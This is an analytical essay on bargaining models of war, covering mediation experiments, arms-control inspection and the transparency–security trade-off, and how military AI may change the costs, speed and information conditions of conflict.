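Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the bargaining part of the theory on 144 people, mostly students. Pairs bargained over a resource worth 100. If they failed to agree, only 70 was left, and a strong player facing a weak one took all of it. The computer assigned each player's strength, so the experiment did not include arming. In one part, the players sent messages to each other before making their demands. In another, they sent messages to a computer that carried out the optimal mediation procedure, which the experimenters had shown to everyone.

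Weak players were much more honest with the computer mediator. When half of all players were strong, the share of weak players who admitted their weakness rose from 31 per cent in direct talks to 57 per cent with the mediator. When a third were strong, it rose from 30 to 64 per cent. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator in either case. In theory, the peace rate could have reached 87.5 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second, but the actual rates were significantly lower.

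One reason is that the optimal procedure leaves strong players indifferent between accepting a settlement and fighting. In the running example, if 10 per cent of weak states lie and claim to be strong, the chance that a strong state offered half faces a strong rival falls from 0.6875 to 0.67. The value of fighting rises to 0.506, which is more than the half on offer. The strong state should now refuse every equal split, so a small amount of dishonesty causes a sudden increase in war. Players in the experiment refused less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel out the benefit of greater honesty.

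This cannot be the whole explanation, because when a third of the players were strong, the optimal procedure did not involve hiding anything from them, and peace still fell short of the prediction. Casella and colleagues found that the players' choices were far from random and that players lost little individually from their mistakes, but those mistakes caused many more conflicts. The experimenters also let some participants act as mediators, untrained and unable to commit to a procedure. In their regression, peace was about 8 percentage points less frequent with these mediators than in direct talks.

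Casella and colleagues recommend caution about Meirowitz and colleagues' result on arming because it relies on the same mediation procedure. Governments have more time and expertise than students in a 90-minute session, but they would also have to trust that the mediator was following the right procedure, which the students could see on a screen.

### Mediators who take sides

So far the mediator has been neutral and has known only what the states told her, but many real mediators have their own intelligence services and interests. Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator with independent information may be more effective if she is biased.

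The earlier example in which B faces a strong or a weak A shows why. A strong A accepts no less than 0.6, and a weak A accepts 0.2. Suppose a mediator knows whether A is strong or weak. If she cares only about peace, she will tell B that A is strong even when A is weak, because an offer of 0.6 is sure to prevent war. B understands this and ignores her. But if she also wants B to do well, she has no reason to recommend 0.6 when A would accept 0.2, so B can believe her when she recommends 0.6.

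Kydd's mediator has to convince a state of something she knows, so her motives matter. The neutral mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model starts out knowing nothing and follows a fixed procedure, even when her wish for peace tempts her to depart from it. Hörner and colleagues accept that a state such as the United States is neither neutral nor powerless when it mediates. But they point out that single states make up less than a third of the mediators in international conflicts, so their model may still fit many cases.

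### Outsiders who intervene by force

Some outsiders promise to protect people instead of proposing terms. At a 2005 summit, the members of the United Nations endorsed the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine that supports international intervention to prevent mass atrocities. In *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022) study how expecting such intervention affects arming, bargaining and war. They find that making war less destructive can be dangerous, as described earlier, and that most interventions change only the terms of peace, not the expected loss from war.

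In the example without talks, protection can make war more likely and reduce joint welfare. Suppose outside help reduces the share of the prize that war destroys from 0.20 to 0.195. A strong state then expects slightly more from fighting, so it can demand more from a weak one, and it loses less in a war with another strong state. The probability of arming rises from 0.60 to 0.66, and the probability of war rises from 0.36 to 0.44. Joint welfare falls to 0.70, even though each war does less damage.

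One might instead try to make weapons more expensive. This works in the 2019 model without talks, where raising the cost of arming, k, from 0.16 to 0.165 lowers the probability of arming to 0.55 and that of war to 0.30. But Meirowitz and colleagues conclude in the 2022 article that a higher cost of arming makes destructive wars more likely. Since two models by the same group give conflicting results on a simple policy, neither is a safe basis for advice without evidence on which better describes a given conflict.

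There is some evidence that expecting help can change behaviour. Drawing mainly on the wars in the Balkans, the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2008 that the hope of humanitarian intervention had emboldened weaker groups to provoke conflicts with stronger opponents. Such groups want outsiders to join their side, whereas the states in the model above both benefit from a less destructive war. But in both cases, intervention reduces what a party expects to lose by entering a conflict.

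### Evidence from real mediation

Mediation is common. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2005) found it in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990. Kyle Beardsley (2011) put the share since the First World War at a third of international crises and half of wars between states. Mediators often arrive because fighting has started, so the higher figure for wars does not show that mediation causes them.

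It is less clear how many of these cases resemble the model. Meirowitz and colleagues include more than 30 territorial disputes that states have taken to international courts or tribunals since the First World War, a figure they take from Paul Huth and Todd Allee. In these cases, too, states let a third party decide the procedure. But the title of an article by Allee and Huth describes legal rulings as "domestic political cover". A leader who uses a court to justify an unpopular concession at home may gain nothing from the court's ability to keep military secrets.

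Statistical studies give the theory some indirect support. In their 2013 draft, Meirowitz and colleagues cite Rauchhaus, who found mediation especially effective when it deals with information that only one side has. Bercovitch and Houston found mediation particularly relevant when the two sides are very uncertain about each other's strength. Dixon and Frazier found that outside involvement can make settlements more likely. However, Savun found that hard information from a mediator is very influential, which fits Kydd's informed mediator better than one who knows only what the parties tell her.

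All such comparisons can mislead because mediators do not choose disputes at random. Suppose that 50 disputes are hard, with a 60 per cent chance of war, and 50 are easy, with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that mediation always reduces the risk by a quarter. If mediators take on 40 of the hard disputes and 10 of the easy ones, 39 per cent of mediated disputes will end in war, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and mediation will look harmful. If they take on 10 hard disputes and 40 easy ones, the figures will be 21 and 52 per cent, and mediation will seem to cut the risk by more than half.

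Even if researchers could randomly assign talks or mediators to disputes, they would miss how these institutions affect arming. Suppose all states expect direct talks that avert a tenth of the wars between strong states, so each arms with probability 0.67. If the talks then fail to take place in a random sample of disputes, war breaks out in 44 per cent of that sample and 40 per cent of the rest. Researchers would correctly conclude that talks help once a dispute has begun. But if states had never expected talks, they would have armed less, and only 36 per cent of disputes would have ended in war. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare how much states arm when they expect different institutions, and secret arming is hard to measure.

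## Arms limits and the problem of inspection

The models of secret arming described so far assume secrecy, but a state could end it by admitting its rival's inspectors. With enough inspection, each side would detect cheating at once, so neither would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman think states so often refuse because of the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspectors who can confirm that a state is not arming also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

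### Deals without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A wants to prevent B from arming. In each period, A either takes a costly action that ends the bargaining, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of the prize. B decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can also spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. B reveals a success at once so that it can use its new strength in bargaining. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. The model has no false alarms, though occasional ones would not change the results much.

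Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share in return. A deal without inspection is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

S is the total amount the deal saves the two states, compared with having no deal. It is also the largest reward A can offer B, since A would be better off without the deal if it offered more. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, so the left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. The right side is what B expects to gain. G is the value to B of arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished.

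If the prize yields 1 in each period and δ is 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that S = 1, k = 0.1, G = 3 and λ = 0.2. The right side is then 0.44, and the deal holds if A has at least a 0.36 chance of detecting a failed attempt. The table shows how this changes when we vary one quantity at a time. For illustration, we hold S and G fixed when varying the other quantities, but in the model they depend on them.

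| Case | Detection chance required |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.2, G = 3, S = 1 | 0.36 |
| Arming is more likely to succeed (λ = 0.25) | 0.52 |
| Success is worth more to B (G = 4) | 0.61 |
| The deal saves twice as much (S = 2) | 0.06 |
| The deal saves half as much (S = 0.5) | 0.97 |

A state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than one without it, because a secret weapons programme would be more likely to succeed quickly. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter less. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a rival can see them and tell them apart from civilian vessels.

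### What inspectors can give away

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection gave A no military advantage, some level of it would always make a deal possible. They assume that periods are short, so B is unlikely to succeed in arming in any one of them. The result holds even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. B would have the same head start without a deal, so a deal with perfect inspection would leave A no more exposed and save both sides money.

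When inspection does help A in war, a deal must also give A at least as much as it could get by attacking B after inspecting it, and give B at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Such a deal is possible only if these two amounts add up to no more than the value of the prize.

Suppose A and B have a total of 10 to divide. A war would leave A with 7 and B with 2, but B would get 5 if it had already armed. S is then 1 and G is 3, as before. Suppose also that A would attack without a deal. If B expelled the inspectors and began to arm, it would have a 0.2 chance of getting 5 and a 0.8 chance of getting 2, which is worth about 2.49 after the cost of arming. B would keep a deal only if it got at least that much, which leaves at most 7.51 for A. If what the inspectors learned raised the value of an attack from 7 to more than 7.51, A would rather attack than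 accept any deal that B would keep.

Now suppose that A's own intelligence detects arming with probability 0.1, and that inspection reduces B's prospects in war by as much as it improves A's.

| A's gain in war from each extra 0.1 of detection | Lowest detection chance that deters B | Highest detection chance that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

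In the second row, any level of openness that gives a detection chance between 0.45 and 0.61 supports a deal. In the third, no level does, because inspection that would catch B often enough to deter it would also make it worthwhile for A to attack. A deal is possible only when the gain is below about 0.13. The detection chance needed to deter B also rises down the table, because A has to keep a larger share when attacking is more attractive, which leaves less to reward B.

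How much inspections reveal about a country's military depends on the weapon and the country. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants, which work slowly and are hard to disguise. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might require searching many military bases, because the work is small-scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also riskier for a secretive state whose army runs the relevant sites than for one whose press already reports on its forces and whose private companies own the plants. In the version of Coe and Vaynman's model where both states can arm, a severe trade-off between transparency and security for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

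Debs and Monteiro had shown that a state might wage preventive war because it could not see whether its rival was arming. Coe and Vaynman trace that uncertainty to a commitment problem, since the rival would reveal everything if the state could promise not to exploit what it saw. Refusing inspection is therefore poor evidence of a secret programme. Without a deal, the rival keeps inspectors out even when the state is certain that the rival is arming, because letting them in would only help the state in a war.

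### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Security Council Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. A deal that verifiably kept them suspended could have spared both Iraq and the United States the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman use the case to test their prediction that no deal is possible when the monitoring state's own intelligence is poor and inspection is dangerous to the other side.

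American intelligence was poor. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. To be sure that the work had stopped, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide it, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office was in charge of his personal security. The United States was also helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

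Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the risk to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. The trade-off explains which sites Iraq protected, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Iraqi leaders also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, which gave them less reason to accept even harmless inspections. And if the American government wanted Saddam gone whether or not he had weapons, it might have rejected any deal that kept him in power.

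### Warships, launchers and missiles

In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited large warships without providing for any inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count ships or measure guns. Talks between the wars on limiting armies and air forces failed. Conscription allowed armies to expand quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to making bombers, so spies could not easily tell whether a state was preparing to cheat.

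Inspectors could have checked the weapons that could not be counted from outside, as they had shown in Germany after the First World War. But Britain did not want them to find out how low its military stocks had fallen, because France might then have lost faith in Britain's promise, made in the Locarno treaty of 1925, to help defend it against Germany. This fits the model only loosely, because Britain feared losing an ally's confidence rather than being attacked by the inspecting state. The American case fits better, because officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. The interwar talks are still a useful test, because the same governments, with the same suspicions of each other, managed to limit only the weapons they could count from outside.

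In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. In 1972 the two countries concluded the SALT I talks without agreeing on any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better intelligence from satellites, which could see launch silos and submarines but could not count the missiles. The negotiators therefore limited the launchers.

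*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives a different explanation, although Vaynman is an author of both studies. It argues that the rockets themselves had changed. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s, the military missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets used well-known launch centres, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but by the 1970s it had reached parity. Comparing the two periods cannot show which of these changes made the agreement possible.

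The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) are a test case for what happens when inspections reveal less. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. Soviet officials thought inspectors would use this access to study weapons the treaty did not cover. The Americans came to realise that Soviet inspectors could demand access to American stealth and radar work, or even to a Kellogg's factory that made Froot Loops, and people in Washington came to call the proposal "Froot Loops".

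In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators found a way to reveal less. The treaty would ban the SS-20 missile but allow the similar SS-25, and the Soviet factory that made the SS-25 had also made the SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two types apart by measuring each missile's second stage, without opening the canister. The 1987 treaty allowed each side to monitor one of the other's factories continuously and to inspect other declared sites at short notice. Both governments knew that some violations might escape detection.

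The Soviet government also changed its mind about the danger. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders concluded that the army was protecting its reputation more than the country, and overruled him. How severe the trade-off seemed therefore depended partly on who was judging it. Besides the change in the sensor, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds with a stronger interest in ending the arms race.

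A neutral inspectorate could have a similar effect to the sensor if it reported only whether a state was complying. Like the confidential mediator described earlier, it would reveal less to each side than direct contact would. But both states would have to trust it to keep military secrets and report violations, and the infiltration of the UN teams in Iraq shows how an inspectorate might fail. Leaving the most sensitive sites uninspected can also help. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics of this gap overlook the possibility that Iran would have rejected a deal that closed it. They also argue that imperfect monitoring may be enough.

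The rivalries in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows the cases are important, but not how much of the spending safer inspection would have prevented.

### Do states want a deal in the first place?

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that inspection is not yet the main problem for today's great powers, because they show little interest in a deal. Their leaders do not think that going without one is harmful enough to worry about. The Cuban Missile Crisis convinced leaders of the danger during the Cold War, and nothing comparable has happened since. In the model, this means that leaders have a low estimate of S, which is what a deal would save. If they halve that estimate, the detection chance needed in the example rises from 0.36 to 0.97. Inspection may then look like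 the obstacle when the underlying problem is that leaders see little need for a deal.

A government that wants a deal may still hold out for better terms. Weisiger points out that American officials would not want to get arms control by making concessions that helped Russia win in Ukraine, while some Russian officials would like to keep arms control as a bargaining chip. Each side also worries that seeming eager will invite further demands. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this kind of delay, because B can only accept A's offer or reject it and end the bargaining.

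Others blame domestic politics, since hawks have often opposed treaties. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the other side was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspection were safe, both governments could accept as much of it as the most sceptical group demanded. This is a good reply to opponents who worry about cheating, but it does not answer those who would reject even a treaty that was certain to be kept. Weisiger expects that a significant faction in the US Congress would oppose any agreement that included concessions.

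Some governments negotiate arms limits to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows this in the history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, wanted to build such defences at twelve sites because he thought American technology was superior. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only by the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Laird then supported strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress was willing to fund at home. When Congress seemed likely to pay for more, his department asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. The final treaty allowed each side two sites.

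The same negotiations show that verification sometimes ranked below other goals. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because it would also have prohibited testing. Laird and his allies preferred a treaty that allowed some tests, and accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could continue to develop the technology.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the desire for superiority does not explain the lack of a deal, since a treaty could give each side the position it would have reached by racing. The naval treaties did something like this by allowing Japan six tons of battleships for every ten of America's. But the two sides must roughly agree on how the race would end. If the United States expects to win a race in missile defence and the Soviet Union expects to keep up, no ratio will satisfy both. Their optimism can then prevent a treaty even if inspection is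 completely safe, just as it can prevent a settlement before a war.

Another theory holds that states limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the interwar records they examined. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and the states never agreed on a definition at the conferences.

### Which technologies are hardest to limit

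Almost every military technology has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for arms control depend on two features of this overlap. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors checking one weapon will also see many others and commercial secrets.

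| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships, aircraft, artillery: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

Nuclear technology is hard to monitor from outside because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaynman and Volpe think these inspections were acceptable partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage in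 nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to other military secrets.

Satellites became harder to limit over time. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could generally tell what each Soviet one was for. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without providing for inspection. During the 1970s satellites became important to ordinary military operations and to commerce, and spacecraft became able to dock with one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

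Vaynman and Volpe call the last group in the table the dead zone. They expect artificial intelligence to belong to it because inspectors might have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, although other states could then detect a violation only after the damage was done.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence covers 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed category over time. The pattern fits their theory, but the test is not strict. They classified the cases themselves, and only two fall into the most favourable group. For the two mixed groups they predict modest prospects, so either a treaty or a failure fits the prediction. They count both the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the failure of the 1964 freeze as support. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty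 in the dead zone, but they treat it as support too because its verification was so weak.

The categories also depend partly on what governments choose to do. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them, which also made the missiles easier to distinguish from space rockets. States could also avoid the problem by giving up a technology's civilian uses along with its military ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which spies could have checked without inspectors, but the civilian economy would have lost the use of them.

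## How military AI changes the conditions for war

Armed forces already use AI to find targets, analyse intelligence and manage supplies. The best-known system is Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports on one map and detects possible targets. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude then recommends which targets to hit and with which weapons, while a person makes the final decision. By April 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to replace Claude because, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Anthropic would not allow its use in fully automated strikes.

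The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. These figures do not show how many targets they would have hit without AI, and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance.

Other states use AI in similar ways. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Ukraine combined commercial satellite images with secret intelligence when it liberated Kherson, and how Israel used systems called Lavender and Gospel for targeting. Iran used AI to track tankers and American helicopters, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). But most military AI is used far from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and medicine.

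### The cost of war

The share of the prize that survives a war, v, reflects everything the two sides lose by fighting, including soldiers' lives. If machines replace soldiers, v may rise. The table shows how the earlier examples change if v rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

| | v = 0.8 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the bargaining range | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Largest first-strike advantage that still allows a safe settlement | 0.25 | 0.11 |
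| Highest total of the two sides' estimates of their own chances that still allows a deal | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Probability that a rival is strong needed for a safe equal split | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Future chance of winning below which a state with a 0.6 chance attacks now | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Smaller losses from war make peace more fragile in every row. The last row barely changes because a higher v also raises what the declining state could get by fighting later, and therefore what its rival must concede. In a model where a government and rebels divide resources, *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) similarly finds that peace can withstand less uncertainty about arms when war is less destructive.

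If only A has the machines, the terms of peace also change. In the running example, war costs A 0.12 and B 0.08. If machines halve A's cost, A expects 0.54 from war instead of 0.48, while B still expects 0.32. A deal is still possible, but A can insist on a larger share.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons could reduce deaths in each war but increase deaths overall, because leaders would start more wars. If the weapons halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

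AI can also make war more expensive. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that a small, specialised model can help cheap drones destroy an adversary's most valuable equipment. If both sides can do this, v falls and peace becomes easier to keep. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, although the American commander had reportedly said in July that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A government that wrongly believes v is 0.9 will bargain as if the right-hand column applied, and may learn of its mistake only by fighting.

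There is little evidence so far that AI spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the targeting was introduced. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, by O'Connor's count. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and GZERO Media warns that people now blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it. In any case, civilian deaths discourage war only if the leaders who choose it suffer some of the consequences.

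### Speed and the advantage of striking first

Faster targeting may increase the advantage of striking first. Suppose again that A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. When v is 0.8, a settlement is just possible. When v is 0.9, A needs 0.63 of the prize and B needs 0.45, so no division makes both safe from attack.

The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day. A government that expects such strikes has more reason to attack first. But Iran kept fighting under Khamenei's son.

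Fearon doubts that AI will favour attackers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he reasons that an army taking territory has to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting expose it to the defender's fire. He also expects cyber attacks to make each side less sure that its own systems will work. If both sides have similar doubts, he thinks this could be "a mild force for peace". In the example, if such doubts reduce each side's chance of winning after a first strike by 0.05, A's chance becomes 0.65 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does. Even when v is 0.9, the two states then need shares of 0.585 and 0.405, which total less than 1, so a settlement is possible. But Fearon accepts that a state could gain a large advantage, at least briefly, if it could disable its rival's command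 systems and protect its own.

A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can also be dangerous. According to AI Frontiers, the belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped bring on a war that became a stalemate in the trenches. It argues that a similar belief about AI exists today.

Nuclear forces are a special case, because even a few surviving weapons can deter an attack. Three NATO members and Russia rely on submarines that are hard to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a thought experiment in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A century of progress would then take a decade, well within the working life of submarines that the United States is still building. AI has shown promise in the search for materials that could improve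 the sensors, but there has been no confirmed breakthrough.

Fearon thinks a disarming strike is unlikely to succeed, because thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 50 submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. The defender can also add decoys or hide weapons in new places. Fearon acknowledges that these countermeasures may create new dangers, and that in an intense crisis each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

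AI Frontiers is more concerned about warning time. Governments have usually had 15 to 30 minutes to assess a nuclear attack, and missiles that steer around sensors could cut this to less than ten. The lost time matters more to a government that might lose all its weapons in the attack, because it is under pressure to launch them at once. A government whose submarines would survive can wait until it knows what has happened.

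### What states can learn about each other

AI may make it harder for states to judge each other's strength. AI Frontiers points out that experts disagree even on how to measure AI models' abilities, and that a good test result would not show how a model will perform in battle.

A state with strong software may also be unable to prove its strength without losing its advantage. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 3/4 if it is strong and 1/4 if it is weak. Suppose a strong A's advantage comes from a secret way into B's air-defence network. If A demonstrates it, B repairs the network and A's chance of winning falls to 1/2. War is then worth only 0.4 to A, so B need not offer more than that. A strong A does better by keeping the secret, rejecting B's low offer and fighting for an expected 0.6.

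But AI could also improve intelligence. In the earlier example with public reports on each state's strength, suppose one state appears strong and the other weak, and they are offered shares of 0.72 and 0.28 respectively. The deal fails only if the state that appears weak is actually strong. This happens in 10 per cent of these cases if the reports are right 90 per cent of the time, but in 1 per cent if they are right 99 per cent of the time.

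That assumes both states see the same reports, but each may rely on its own AI system. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) compared several language models' assessments of the situation on 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran. In most of the assessments, the situation had moved beyond threats towards open conflict, but some gave more weight to the remaining signs of diplomacy. Two governments using different models could therefore disagree about whether a threat is a bluff.

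Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could expose some secrets while making others harder to discover. It might infer protected information from public data, which would help states learn more about each other's existing forces. But a state might also make military discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports an experiment on how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects decisions. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a game about a crisis between fictional nuclear powers. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The rival's moves were the same for both groups and became more aggressive over three rounds.

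The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, in the overall force of those measures, in which parts of the rival's military network they targeted, or in how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. In the first round, 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices were of medium intensity, compared with 36 per cent of the informed group's. After large conventional strikes in the third round, the uninformed group responded significantly more aggressively than the informed group, but did not use nuclear weapons.

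CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. A sample of 29 is also too small to rule out moderate differences. The one significant difference could be due to chance. Even if knowledge had no effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result 26 per cent of the time.

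### How quickly a lead becomes military strength

A lead in AI can cause a preventive war if it changes the balance of power quickly. In the earlier example with v = 0.8, a state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.5 within a year, but not if the same fall takes two years.

Armed forces have usually been slow to absorb AI. Maven took about nine years to grow from a tool for searching drone footage into a system that supports a large war. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, trained operators and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that abundant AI is no use to an armed force that cannot absorb it.

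Some advantages could appear more suddenly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that plans far enough ahead to set traps its opponent cannot foresee. A small improvement in planning could make many new operations possible at once. A rival that expected such a jump might even attack the AI programme.

The spread of AI and military knowledge limits how far ahead any state can get. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can license commercial models instead of building their own. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Cheap weapons can also spread quickly to armed groups. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although such groups have so far learned from war zones how to operate drones themselves, not how to use AI.

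But diffusion can give the leader a motive for war, because the leader knows that its advantage will not last. Suppose AI has raised A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, and B will catch up within a year. A is now the declining state in the example above, so it attacks while it is ahead. If B needs two years to catch up, A can wait. Rapid diffusion can therefore be more dangerous than slow diffusion. These probabilities are illustrative, since no one knows how much a lead in AI improves a state's chance of winning.

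### Letting machines carry out threats

Automating a nuclear threat might make it more credible. A rival may not believe that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but a computer would do so if programmed to. Similarly, in a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves it to the other driver to swerve. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

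Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in preregistered experiments with UK members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The experiments randomly varied whether the threat was ambiguous, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear and automated. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made participants more willing to give in. All three samples provided some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

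Members of the public, though not the MPs, thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending than ambiguous threats did, so a state that gains from such a threat may later face a better-armed opponent. A real government would also find it hard to check whether the system existed and whether its owner could secretly switch it off.

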